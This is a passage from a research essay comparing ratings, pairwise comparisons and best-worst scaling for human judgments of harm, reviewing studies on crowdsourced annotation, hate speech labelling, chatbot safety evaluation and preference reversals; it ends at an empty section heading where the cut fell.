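The most striking result of 2014, for city distances, mostly disappeared when the error was revised from 46%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, to a much more believable 20%. After the revision, ratings did slightly better than comparisons for taglines, but comparisons still did better in the other six tasks, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

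Part of that lead may come from ties. The researchers counted two equal ratings as half an error, while people in the comparison version had to choose. This raises the error rate for ratings when people often repeat a number, as they probably did when counting spelling mistakes. The effect would be larger on a five-point harm scale, where two replies that differ in harm often both get a 3.

In all seven tasks, people finished the comparison version in 27% to 56% less time than the rating version. But these times are for whole tasks, and the comparison version may have required fewer answers because it presented the items in pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task formed five pairs, each comparison took about 6 seconds and each rating took 7.

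None of the tasks was about harm, and most used material that people can take in at a glance. A 300-word chatbot reply takes over a minute to read, so raters comparing two such replies spend most of their time reading, and the comparison takes about as long as rating both. Comparing two replies to the same prompt takes a little less time because the rater reads the prompt only once.

### The error falls at the same rate

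Even if comparisons are less noisy than ratings, they may not give better scores, because each one conveys less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurate the scores can be when many answers are pooled. In their model, each of d items has a true score, and a rating equals that score plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, but σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the whole comparison, written as √2σ in the earlier formula. People give n answers in total, spread evenly over the items for ratings or over all possible pairs for comparisons.

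The theorem concerns the average squared error per item, for the best possible method of estimation and the least favourable set of true scores:

Ratings: error = s² × d/n

Comparisons: 0.0008κ × σ² × d/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

The line for ratings follows from the ordinary rule for averages. With n ratings split evenly across d items, each item gets n/d ratings, and averaging them divides the noise variance by n/d. With 100 items, 2,000 ratings and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the squared error is 100 × 100/2,000 = 5, so a typical score is off by about 2.2 points.

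The line for comparisons gives only a lower and an upper limit. Both depend on κ, the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one for the most lopsided pair the model allows. This product is 0.25 when the items hardly differ and shrinks towards zero as they spread out. The upper limit then rises steeply, because the gap between two items is hard to estimate when nearly everyone votes the same way.

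In both formats, the error is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves it and doubling the number of items doubles it. According to the theorem, this holds for comparisons even though the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, provided there are enough answers. The choice of format therefore depends on how noisy each answer is and how widely the items are spread. The exception is when the pairs are badly connected. If they form a single chain, Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error can grow at least with the cube of the number of items, instead of the square.

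The limits are too far apart to show which format is better for most real tasks. Even at κ = 0.25, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. At that value, the theorem proves comparisons better only when their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in ratings, and proves ratings better only when comparisons are more than 70 times as noisy. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower limit in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, which makes it easier to prove that ratings are better but not that comparisons are.

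### The information in one comparison

A standard calculation gives a sharper answer for any particular pair. Fisher information measures how much one answer adds to the precision of an estimate. After many answers, the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. For a comparison of two items whose scores differ by g, the information about g is:

φ(g/σ)² / (σ² × Φ(g/σ) × [1 − Φ(g/σ)])

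Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left, as before. For two equally harmful items, φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5, so the information is 0.159/(0.25σ²), or about 0.64/σ². It drops quickly as the gap widens:

| Gap between the two items | Share of answers that pick the worse item | Information in one comparison | Comparisons needed to match one evenly matched pair |
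|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64/σ² | 1 |
| σ | 84% | 0.44/σ² | 1.5 |
| 2σ | 98% | 0.13/σ² | 4.9 |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 0.015/σ² | 44 |

This is why adaptive methods favour close pairs. Comparing an obviously harmful reply with a harmless one yields almost no information, though it can check whether raters are paying attention. If σ is 20 points on the slider, the 88 points between A and D are 4.4σ, and fewer than one answer in 100,000 should rank them in the wrong order. The eight points between B and C are only 0.4σ, so comparing them yields close to the maximum information, at 0.60/σ².

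Most chatbot traffic is harmless, so random pairing would nearly always match the few harmful replies with harmless ones, and the answers wouldn't show how the harmful replies differ from one another. Ratings don't have this problem in the model, because a rating of an item is equally informative whatever the other items are.

### One comparison against two ratings

A person who reads two replies can give either one comparison or two ratings. If each rating has independent noise of variance s², the difference between the two has variance 2s², so the ratings provide 1/(2s²) of information about the gap between the replies. A comparison of two evenly matched replies provides 0.64/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The comparison is therefore more informative when σ is less than 1.13s.

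If people compared two items by silently rating both and subtracting, σ would be √2 × s, or 1.41s, and the comparison would have only 64% of the information in the two ratings. The other 36% would be lost because differences of 3 points and 30 points would both be recorded as "C is worse". To be as informative as the two ratings, a comparison has to be about 20% less noisy than the difference between them.

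Only some of the Mechanical Turk tasks seem to pass this test. In a longer version of the work, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues (2016) conclude from the lower error rates that σ is typically below 1.41s, but that bound is too high to show that comparisons do better. As a rough estimate, if all the pairs in a task had the same gap, the revised errors would imply that comparisons of circles are about 39% less noisy than the difference between two ratings, but comparisons of city distances only about 12% less noisy.

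These calculations assume that the same person rates both items, so that strictness cancels out. In a large project, two different people will often rate them. If s is 10 points and raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 15, the information about the gap falls from 0.0050 to 0.0015. A comparison still provides 0.0032, even if people make it by silently rating both items, because one person's strictness affects both equally. Comparisons can therefore be more informative than ratings without being less noisy, as long as raters differ a lot in strictness and nobody corrects for it.

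If raters do share a scale, ratings have a further advantage when there are more than two items. A rating of D helps place it relative to every other item, while a comparison of D with C directly places D only relative to C. For a large set of closely matched items, with every pair compared equally often, the same formulas show that at σ = 1.13s a comparison is worth one rating, instead of the two it is worth for a single pair.

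### Tests with pooled answers

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeated this 100 times, and compared the resulting scores with the truth. They measured the accuracy of the order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Tau, comparisons | Tau, ratings |
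|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks, and ratings were very slightly closer to the true values for spelling. But the figures for city distances are suspect. A tau of 0.085 means that the pooled ratings put only 54% of pairs in the right order, yet by the revised count individual raters got 80% of their consecutive pairs right, and pooling five people should improve on that. A few extreme guesses may have distorted the averages, since one answer of 20,000 miles outweighs four sensible ones in an average but counts as only one vote in a comparison. Or the pooled results, which are identical in the 2014 and 2015 papers, may still contain whatever produced the original error of 46%.

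In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings on a five-point scale. Rankings from random halves of each group correlated at 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. But the experts made about twelve times as many comparisons (45,900) as ratings (3,750).

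Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons keep their advantage when both formats have the same number of answers. This is stronger evidence, but the design may still favor comparisons. All five experts in a group compared the same pairs, so a painting that happened to be paired with weak ones could rise in all five rankings, and the statistic would count this as agreement. The ratings also placed 50 paintings on only five levels, which leaves many ties.

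Ratings did well in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested six rating forms on 100 Amazon product reviews, with ten people per form judging how positive each review was. For a reference ranking, the researchers also collected about 4,000 answers by repeated best-worst scaling, in which each round sorts the items into three groups, so three rounds give 27 levels. With only one answer per review, sliders came closer to this ranking than the other forms. The average of ten answers on a single slider correlated at 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings, and a seven-point scale did equally well.

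Han and colleagues conclude that a slider gives similar results to repeated best-worst scaling with much less work. They also cite a bias-labelling study in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. Their own experiment didn't include plain pairwise comparisons, and it used reviews, where most people can agree on what a very positive one looks like. When the same team used sliders to rate replies in a dialogue, different people's ratings correlated at only about 0.3. Harm ratings probably resemble the dialogue ratings more than the review ratings.

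### Time per answer

Paintings can be much faster to compare than to rate. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) timed five people, who took an average of 10.71 seconds to make a comparison and 27.28 seconds to give a rating. People take in two paintings quickly, so apparently most of the rating time went to choosing a number.

Comparisons were only slightly faster than ratings in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where eight people judged how well captions described images and answered ten questions in each format. A rating took 10.16 seconds, a choice between two captioned images took 9.45, and a choice between two captions for the same image took 9.52. Minni and colleagues say the saving was small because comparisons require extra reading. Most of the saving also came from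 one slow participant, without whom comparing two captioned images would have saved less than 0.2 seconds per question.

People agreed more often on comparisons than on ratings. Two people agreed on 95% of the choices between captioned images and 90% of the choices between captions for one image. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, agreement was 85%. The 95% is inflated because the pairs were easy, with an average gap of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. The pairs of captions for one image were 1.16 points apart, slightly closer than the average pair in the rating task, so it is fairer to compare the 90% with the 85%. The researchers also dropped tied ratings, which probably raised the 85% by removing some of the hardest pairs. Comparisons therefore probably had a small advantage, but ten questions and eight people are too few to establish its size.

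### Testing both formats first

No general result shows which format will give more information for a particular set of chatbot replies. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. The test must also measure how long the answers take in each format, because the budget pays for hours of work.

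Harm has no known true values, but a developer can treat a large group's average ratings of a set of replies as the truth, though this slightly favours ratings over comparisons. Suppose new raters' scores scatter around those averages with a standard deviation, s, of 15 points, and 75% of people in the comparison test pick the worse reply when two replies are 10 points apart. In Thurstone's model, 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.67σ, so σ is also about 15 points. With equal noise, one comparison of closely matched replies is worth about 1.27 ratings in a large project.

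If a rating takes 30 seconds and a comparison takes 50, a person can give 120 ratings or make 72 comparisons in an hour. Those comparisons provide only as much information as about 92 ratings, so ratings are the better use of the hour. If the replies are short and a comparison takes 35 seconds, the person can make about 103 comparisons, which provide as much information as 131 ratings, and comparisons become the better choice. With 30-second ratings, the two formats are equally efficient when a comparison takes about 38 seconds.

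## Experiments on hateful, offensive and biased text

Tests on paintings and product reviews are only indirect evidence of how people will judge harm. A few studies have tried comparisons on hateful, offensive or biased text, and several of them justify this by citing the same experiment on positive and negative words.

### The sentiment experiment

Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored 3,207 English terms by how positive or negative they are. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". Crowdworkers rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), with 20 ratings per term. For best-worst scaling, the researchers arranged the terms in 6,414 sets of four, and ten people picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Both formats therefore used about 64,000 answers. Then the researchers calculated each format's split-half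 reliability from the ranks:

| Terms | Number | Split-half reliability, best-worst | Split-half reliability, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with "can", "might" or similar | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Negative phrases with "not", "never" or similar | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Positive phrases with "not", "never" or similar | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

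Best-worst scaling needed three answers per term in each half to reach a split-half reliability of 0.95, while ratings needed ten. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that the advantage of best-worst scaling is largest for linguistically complex terms. Chatbot replies are far more complex than a phrase such as "nothing wrong", so this would be a strong argument for comparing replies rather than rating them.

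But the gap in the bottom row probably overstates the advantage, because a correlation depends on how much the items differ. If phrases like "not hurt" and "nothing wrong" are all about equally positive, raters have little to distinguish, and 0.17 may be close to the right result. The Reddit data from Hada and colleagues show the same effect. Their best model's predictions correlated at 0.886 with the scores of all comments, but at only 0.781 for comments in the middle half of the scale, even though its average squared error was slightly smaller there (0.022 against 0.025).

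Best-worst scaling still reached a split-half reliability of 0.79 on the same narrow group of phrases, perhaps partly because both halves of the answers came from the same sets of four. If a group of terms were all equally positive and judges never made mistakes, a term that shared its sets with very negative words would be chosen as the most positive more often than one grouped with positive words. Both halves would contain the same choices, so the split-half reliability would be 1 even though the terms were equally positive. For a term of exactly average positivity in eight random sets, the other terms in those sets typically move its score by about 0.18 on the scale from −1 to 1. Real judges make mistakes, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

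The published figures contain a hint of this. With reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.17, the full sets of scores for the positive negated phrases should correlate at roughly 0.5 if the two formats measured the same thing, but they correlated at −0.05. The correlation across all the terms was 0.93, so luck can't have distorted the scores much overall. Anyone repeating the experiment could avoid the problem by drawing different sets for each half.

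Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers rate 180 terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. The two ratings differed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, equivalent to about 16 points on a 0-to-100 slider. Workers changed their answers more often after longer intervals. This is good evidence that a person's ratings vary over time, but they report no such test for best-worst answers, which may vary too.

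### Three labelling schemes for the same tweets

For *Annotating Hate Speech* (2019), Poletto, Basile and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three separate tasks. In one, they marked whether each tweet contained hate speech. In another, they rated it on a five-level scale from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). The third task used best-worst scaling, with each tweet appearing in four sets.

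The researchers then trained the same simple classifier on each set of labels and tested it on held-out tweets. The classifier needs yes/no labels, so they tried several cut-offs for the average ratings and the best-worst scores. They measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tweets that are hateful and the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hateful tweets with the F1 for the rest.

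| Labels | Cut-off | Tweets counted as hateful | F1 for hateful tweets | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | none | 16% | 0.354 | 0.627 |
| Rating | −0.5 | 25% | 0.359 | 0.585 |
| Rating | −1.0 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.594 |
| Rating | −1.5 | 4% | 0.047 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst | 0 | 45% | 0.599 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst | 0.25 | 26% | 0.439 | 0.635 |
| Best-worst | 0.5 | 13% | 0.281 | 0.601 |
| Best-worst | 0.75 | 4% | 0.060 | 0.518 |

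Best-worst scaling has the highest macro-F1, at 0.644, and Poletto and colleagues conclude that it gives slightly better training material than either alternative. But macro-F1 depends on the share of tweets that count as hateful. A classifier that catches 70% of hateful tweets and clears 70% of the others has a macro-F1 of 0.70 if 45% of the tweets are hateful and 0.61 if 16% are. That nine-point difference, which comes from the share alone, is much larger than the gap between 0.644 and 0.627. A looser cut-off also gives the classifier more hateful examples to learn from, with 1,782 at the loosest best-worst cut-off compared with 635 under yes/no.

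Comparing rows with similar shares of hateful tweets is fairer. With about 1,020 tweets counted as hateful, best-worst labels gave 0.635 and ratings gave 0.585, so best-worst scaling still did better than ratings. However, yes/no labels did slightly better than best-worst labels. With 635 hateful tweets, yes/no labels gave 0.627, compared with about 0.61 from interpolating between the best-worst rows. The differences are small enough that another sample of tweets might reverse them.

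The ratings also had a disadvantage unrelated to their format, because the rating task asked about the opinion a tweet expressed and not directly about hate. A rating of −1 meant negative but polite. The researchers gave the example of a tweet complaining that migrants always get a seat and never pay, which they rated −1 and labelled "no" for hate speech. A cut-off of −0.5 counts such tweets as hateful, while a cut-off of −1.5 leaves only 145 hateful examples.

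A deeper weakness of the test is that each classifier had to predict labels from its own scheme. A high score means that the labels are easy to predict from a tweet's words, but they may still be wrong. If annotators had called every tweet containing the word "terrorist" hateful and every other tweet harmless, the classifier would have scored almost perfectly.

Poletto and colleagues contrast their finding with *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, in which women and men judged 400 statements about women. They report that this study didn't find ranking better than rating. Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella (2022), in *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex*, scored a lexicon of hate words with both five-point ratings and best-worst scaling. Some words got opposite scores in the two formats, so a filter built on that lexicon would treat those words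 differently depending on the format used.

### Bias in messages of praise

Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, had the same four trained linguists use both formats, which is rare in this literature. The linguists read messages in which employees praised a colleague, looking for remarks such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" They first checked 227 sentences for six categories of workplace bias and agreed only modestly, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. The researchers then used best-worst scaling on 107 sentences in which annotators had seen bias, asking which sentence in each set was the most strongly biased and which the least.

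The best-worst scores had a split-half reliability of 0.84 and a rank correlation of 0.72 with a much cheaper measure, the share of the four annotators who marked any bias in the sentence. Glenn and colleagues therefore argue that a team can get the benefits of best-worst scaling by keeping every annotator's label instead of only the majority label.

The share of annotators who call a sentence biased only partly predicts its rank, since a correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in the ranks. Four annotators can produce only a few different shares, so a larger group would probably do better, but the share would still measure how many people notice bias, not how bad it is. If all four notice a faint bias in one sentence and a gross insult in another, both get 100%. For the replies about the barking dog, yes/no votes from many people might separate B from C quite well. They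 would not separate D from a reply that explained how to kill the dog, since almost everyone would call both harmful.

Glenn and colleagues have stronger evidence about annotation time. Labelling a sentence took 25 seconds and comparing a set of four took 60 seconds, with about two sets for every sentence. Each annotator therefore spent around 45 minutes labelling the 107 sentences and 3.5 hours on best-worst answers. Using one set per sentence would have reduced the best-worst time to about 1.8 hours but halved the number of answers. The annotators had already read the sentences once when they started comparing them, which may have made the comparisons faster.

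Best-worst scores are also hard to extend to new data. If the company collects more messages next year, Glenn and colleagues say it has to annotate both batches together in a new job, because a score has meaning only relative to the other sentences in the same job. If annotators instead vote on whether each sentence is biased, the company only has to annotate the new messages, though the annotators' standards may have changed in the meantime.

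### Reddit and Wikipedia comments

In a larger study, Hada and colleagues applied best-worst scaling to whole comments to build the Ruddit dataset. Their 725 American crowdworkers gave 95,255 answers about 6,000 comments. Half of the comments came from Reddit forums on chosen topics such as world news, a quarter from a forum for debating controversial opinions, and a quarter from random forums. The researchers favoured comments with very negative or agitated words to include more offensive material.

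The scores seem to reflect more than vocabulary, since comments with enthusiastic swearing, such as "Hell yes", could score low. But the scores' split-half reliability of 0.88 has the same weakness as the sentiment figures, because both halves came from the same sets.

Only 25 of the 6,000 comments fall in the most offensive tenth of the score range, despite the effort to find offensive ones. A comment with 48 judgments reaches that range only if people pick it as the most offensive at least 39 times. A developer who wants to train a model to separate severe abuse from rudeness would have few examples to use.

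Hada and colleagues expected comparisons to protect against desensitisation, reasoning that a person who no longer finds moderate insults offensive can still tell which of two is worse. This is plausible, but Ruddit has no absolute ratings of the same comments, so we can't tell from it whether comparisons were steadier.

Jigsaw, a Google team, used simple pairwise comparisons for a competition in 2021–22. Entrants built models to score about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. Jigsaw checked the scores against several hundred thousand judgments in which expert raters picked the more toxic of two comments. It had earlier asked people to judge single comments and taken a majority vote, but it found that people had different thresholds for toxicity and accepted the criticism that voting discards information. It describes choosing between two comments as a much easier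 task.

Jigsaw cautions that people often choose at random when both comments are harmless. It reports much higher agreement when one comment is obviously worse, but gives no figure. Several raters often judged the same pair, and they could disagree about which comment was worse.

Jigsaw judged entrants by their average agreement with the raters, so random choices by raters limit how well any model can score. If raters chose at random on 40% of the pairs and agreed completely on the rest, even a perfect model would match only about 80% of their answers. Jigsaw does not compare the pairwise judgments with its earlier single-comment labels in its description of the competition, although both covered Wikipedia discussions.

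### Harmful chatbot replies

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which the same people both rated and compared a set of model outputs for harm, so that researchers could test one format against the other. Several recent projects came close.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which three to five reviewers saw two replies to each of 2,000 prompts. They rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3, then chose the more helpful reply and the one that better balanced helpfulness against avoiding harm. They weren't asked which reply was more harmful. That question would have provided most of the missing comparison between pairwise and absolute judgments of harm. The safety ratings also weren't fully absolute, because reviewers could compare the two replies as they rated them.

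Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, measures both absolute and relative safety in *Command A* (2025), but language models do most of the judging. Cohere calls relative safety the more challenging of the two, the opposite of Jigsaw's view. The wording of the question may explain this. If two replies are equally safe, the judge has to pick the higher-quality one, so an answer may have nothing to do with harm. Cohere's jury of models agreed with people on 77.7% of these comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55.

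Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, combined absolute judgments with comparisons. Seventeen pairs of students read replies from three small models to the same prompts, 984 of which remained after cleaning. They gave 0 to harmless replies and ranked the harmful ones from 1 to 3. The zeros separate harmless replies from harmful ones, but the meaning of the other numbers depends on the other replies to the same prompt. A reply marked 1 is the least harmful of the three if the others are marked 2 and 3, but the most harmful if both others are marked 0. Atil and colleagues warn about this and avoid the usual agreement statistics, yet they report average ratings of 1.01, 1.01 and 0.80 for the three models, which mix both meanings. The share of each model's replies marked above zero (58%, 61% and 49%) is easier to interpret.

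The closest recent case with plain pairs is Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*. Three people compared 500 pairs each from a dataset of images, requests and replies, choosing the riskier item or a tie. All the items already had labels on a five-level safety scale:

| Labels of the two items | People agreed with the labelled order | People reversed it | People called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
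| One level apart | 61.8% | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| Two or more levels apart | 80.2% | 5.8% | 14.0% |

People saw a difference in 32.4% of pairs in which both items had the same label. Some of those choices may be noise, but others probably reflect differences that a five-level scale is too coarse to record. AI models assigned the labels, so the study compares human judgments with machine ratings. It can't show whether the same three people would have been more or less consistent if they had rated the items on the five-level scale themselves.

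Many evaluations of harmful outputs use ratings alone. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies on a five-point harm scale, and their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.53 for replies by Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for replies by GPT-4o. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used a five-point scale for eight model releases and found that the larger disagreements were mostly over replies by Mistral's models. Agreement can therefore vary widely within the same format, which is another reason not to compare formats across studies.

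The study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues is still the best example of a recent test of both formats by experts. It also suggests checking for raters' personal habits in any future test on harm. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on the five-point scale, and the share of their ratings at the two ends ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons reduced these habits but did not remove them. Some experts never called a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of pairs, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

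### Order, minutes and cut-offs

The reliability figures from these studies mostly measure whether a format puts items in the same order twice. This favours comparisons, because they directly record only order. In the sentiment experiment, a rating of 0 showed, without reference to other terms, that workers considered a term neither positive nor negative. The split-half test did not take this extra information into account.

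Counting answers also ignores how long each one takes. Kiritchenko and Mohammad needed three best-worst answers per term to match ten ratings, which saves 70% of the time if every answer takes equally long. At the speeds Glenn and colleagues recorded, a best-worst answer takes 2.4 times as long as a label, so three of them take as long as 7.2 labels and the saving shrinks to 28%. It disappears once a best-worst answer takes 3.3 times as long as a rating, which could easily happen with long chatbot replies. If a reply takes 75 seconds to read and 10 to rate, and choosing the best and worst of four takes 20 seconds after reading them all, a rating takes 85 seconds and a best-worst answer takes 320, nearly four times as long. Comparing two replies at a time requires less reading per answer, but each answer settles only one pair.

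Poletto and colleagues were the only ones to try several cut-offs on both ratings and comparative scores, and their best result shows how little a best-worst cut-off means on its own. Each set has one most hateful and one least hateful tweet, so the scores average about zero whatever the tweets are about. A cut-off of 0 would count something like half of any collection as hateful, even a collection of tweets about gardening. (Their results table implies 45% for the hate speech tweets, though their text gives 41%.)

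Stricter cut-offs have the same problem. With error-free judges and many sets, a cut-off of 0.5 on the best-worst score always selects roughly the top fifth of a batch. About half of the selected posts will be harmless if a tenth of the batch is hateful, and about half of the hateful posts will be missed if they make up two fifths of it.

Ratings also shift with the batch, as Parducci's experiments showed, but nobody seems to have measured which format shifts more on harmful text. A direct test would set a cut-off in each format on one batch of posts and apply it to a second batch with a different proportion of hateful posts. Some posts would need to appear in both batches to link the best-worst scores. A separate panel would decide which posts in the second batch should be removed, and the researchers would count how many each cut-off misclassified.

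## Why a person's ratings and comparisons can disagree

Experiments on gambling, lawsuits and chatbot replies suggest that a person's ratings and comparisons would often put the same items in different orders, even with enough answers to average out noise, because the form of a question can change which features of an item people notice. Thurstone's model and the Rasch model don't allow for this, because both assume that an item has one harm score and that people's answers depart from it only through noise and habits such as strictness.

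### The same bets, chosen and priced

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one and asked which they would rather play:

| | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

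About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet in 51% of the pairs, but they put a higher price on the long shot in 88%. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students priced the long shot higher. Choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher was rare, and 144 students never did it.

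Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was about the same whether their prices later contradicted the choice (3.10) or agreed with it (3.06). In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, after being reminded of their earlier answers and allowed to change them. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the pairs where they had chosen the safe bet, compared with 11% for the opposite switch. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

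A person can repeatedly choose one option over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three. The student priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safe bet at 400 every time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the chance of losing. People who choose between bets have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether preference reversals could be noise. They inferred each bet's value from a person's repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money, and the reversals largely disappeared. When they asked the same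 people to state the values directly, the reversals came back.

However, a harm rating is more like a rating of how attractive a bet is than like a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people rely mainly on the odds both when they rate a bet's attractiveness and when they choose between bets, so the pricing experiments don't show that harm ratings and comparisons will conflict. The risk is greater if raters must answer in the same unit as something in the text. If they had to express harm in dollars of damage, they might rate a reply as more harmful just because it mentioned a $5,000 vet's bill.

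### Features that are hard to judge alone

Ratings and comparisons also differ in how many items a person sees at once. The psychologist Christopher Hsee argued that people give little weight to a feature that is hard to judge on its own, and more weight to it when they see two items side by side. He called this evaluability. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. So the cover matters most when people judge one dictionary alone, and the number of entries matters more when they can compare it with a dictionary that has 20,000.

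Suppose two chatbot replies recommend tablets to make a dog drowsy. One is friendly but gives three times the safe dose, while the other is curt and gives the safe dose. Most raters don't know how many tablets a dog can take, but they all notice rudeness, so someone who sees the replies on different days might rate the friendly one 35 for harm and the curt one 45. If the same person sees the replies side by side, the difference in dose is obvious, and they may well decide that the friendly one is more harmful.

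In other cases, comparing replies side by side draws attention away from the danger. Take reply D, which explains how to drug the neighbour's dog, and a politer version that adds a few kind words about the animal before the same instructions. Rated separately, both might get about 90. In a comparison, the instructions are identical, so people choose by tone. If 90% of people pick the blunter version as more harmful, the Bradley-Terry model places the two replies as far apart as it would place D and B, the noise gadget, if 90% of people judged D worse. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn that bluntness is harmful, but not that instructions for drugging dogs are.

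Comparisons are most useful when the dangerous detail differs between the two replies. When both replies contain it, a rating is more likely to reflect the danger, provided the rater can recognise it without a second reply for contrast.

### Harmful "for an insult"

People can call an eagle large and a cabin small without contradicting themselves, because they judge the eagle against other birds and the cabin against other buildings. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that moral outrage works the same way. When people judge one wrong alone, they compare it with other wrongs of the same kind that come to mind. Someone thinking about a child's burns may recall other household accidents, but not a ruined reputation or a shrinking dolphin population.

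To test this, they recruited 1,035 Texans eligible for jury service and wrote three pairs of lawsuits, each with one case about a physical injury and one about a financial loss. In one pair, the first case involved a drug company that had ignored the rules for childproof caps, and a five-year-old who swallowed the pills was left with permanently weakened lungs. In the second, a company had sold 1,000 repainted luxury cars as new. Every company made about $150 million a year, and a jury had already ordered it to pay $500,000 in compensation, so those figures couldn't explain a difference in punishment.

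Each person first judged one case alone. They then read the other case in the pair, said whether the second company deserved less, the same or more punishment than the first, and set its punishment. Two thirds of participants set punitive damages in dollars, and the rest used a scale from 0 to 8.

The median award for a physical injury, averaged over the three cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Ratings on the 0-to-8 scale shifted similarly, so the effect isn't limited to dollar awards. Sunstein and colleagues call such shifts "judgment reversals", but they report how much the awards changed, not how many cases changed rank.

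The procedure may have caused part of the increase. Someone who fines a carmaker $1 million and then says the drug company deserves more has to write a larger number. The $2.25 million may therefore reflect a wish to be consistent with the first award as well as a fuller view of the injury.

Awards in real courts provide some support. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) discuss an analysis by Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells of the ratio of punitive damages to compensation in each case (*Is Incoherence Outrageous?*). Juries set about the same ratio whether or not anyone had suffered a bodily injury. Judges, who see many kinds of case, set a far higher ratio for bodily injuries. Sunstein and colleagues welcome the result but note that nobody has shown directly that judges think about other kinds of case when they set an award.

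A harm rater might similarly give a vicious insult an 80 because it is extreme for an insult, and slightly wrong medical advice a 50 because it is mild for medical advice. A filter with a cut-off at 60 would then block the insult and let the advice through. But if the rater saw both together, they might say the advice is worse because it could put someone in hospital.

Collecting comparisons won't reveal this problem unless some pairs mix different kinds of harm. Developers often compare replies to the same prompt, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF, and two replies to a medical question usually carry the same kind of risk. Such comparisons don't set medical replies against insults, so they can't show which are worse. Experienced reviewers who see every kind of harm may be less affected, as judges seem to be, but this is a guess.

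### Chatbot replies judged both ways

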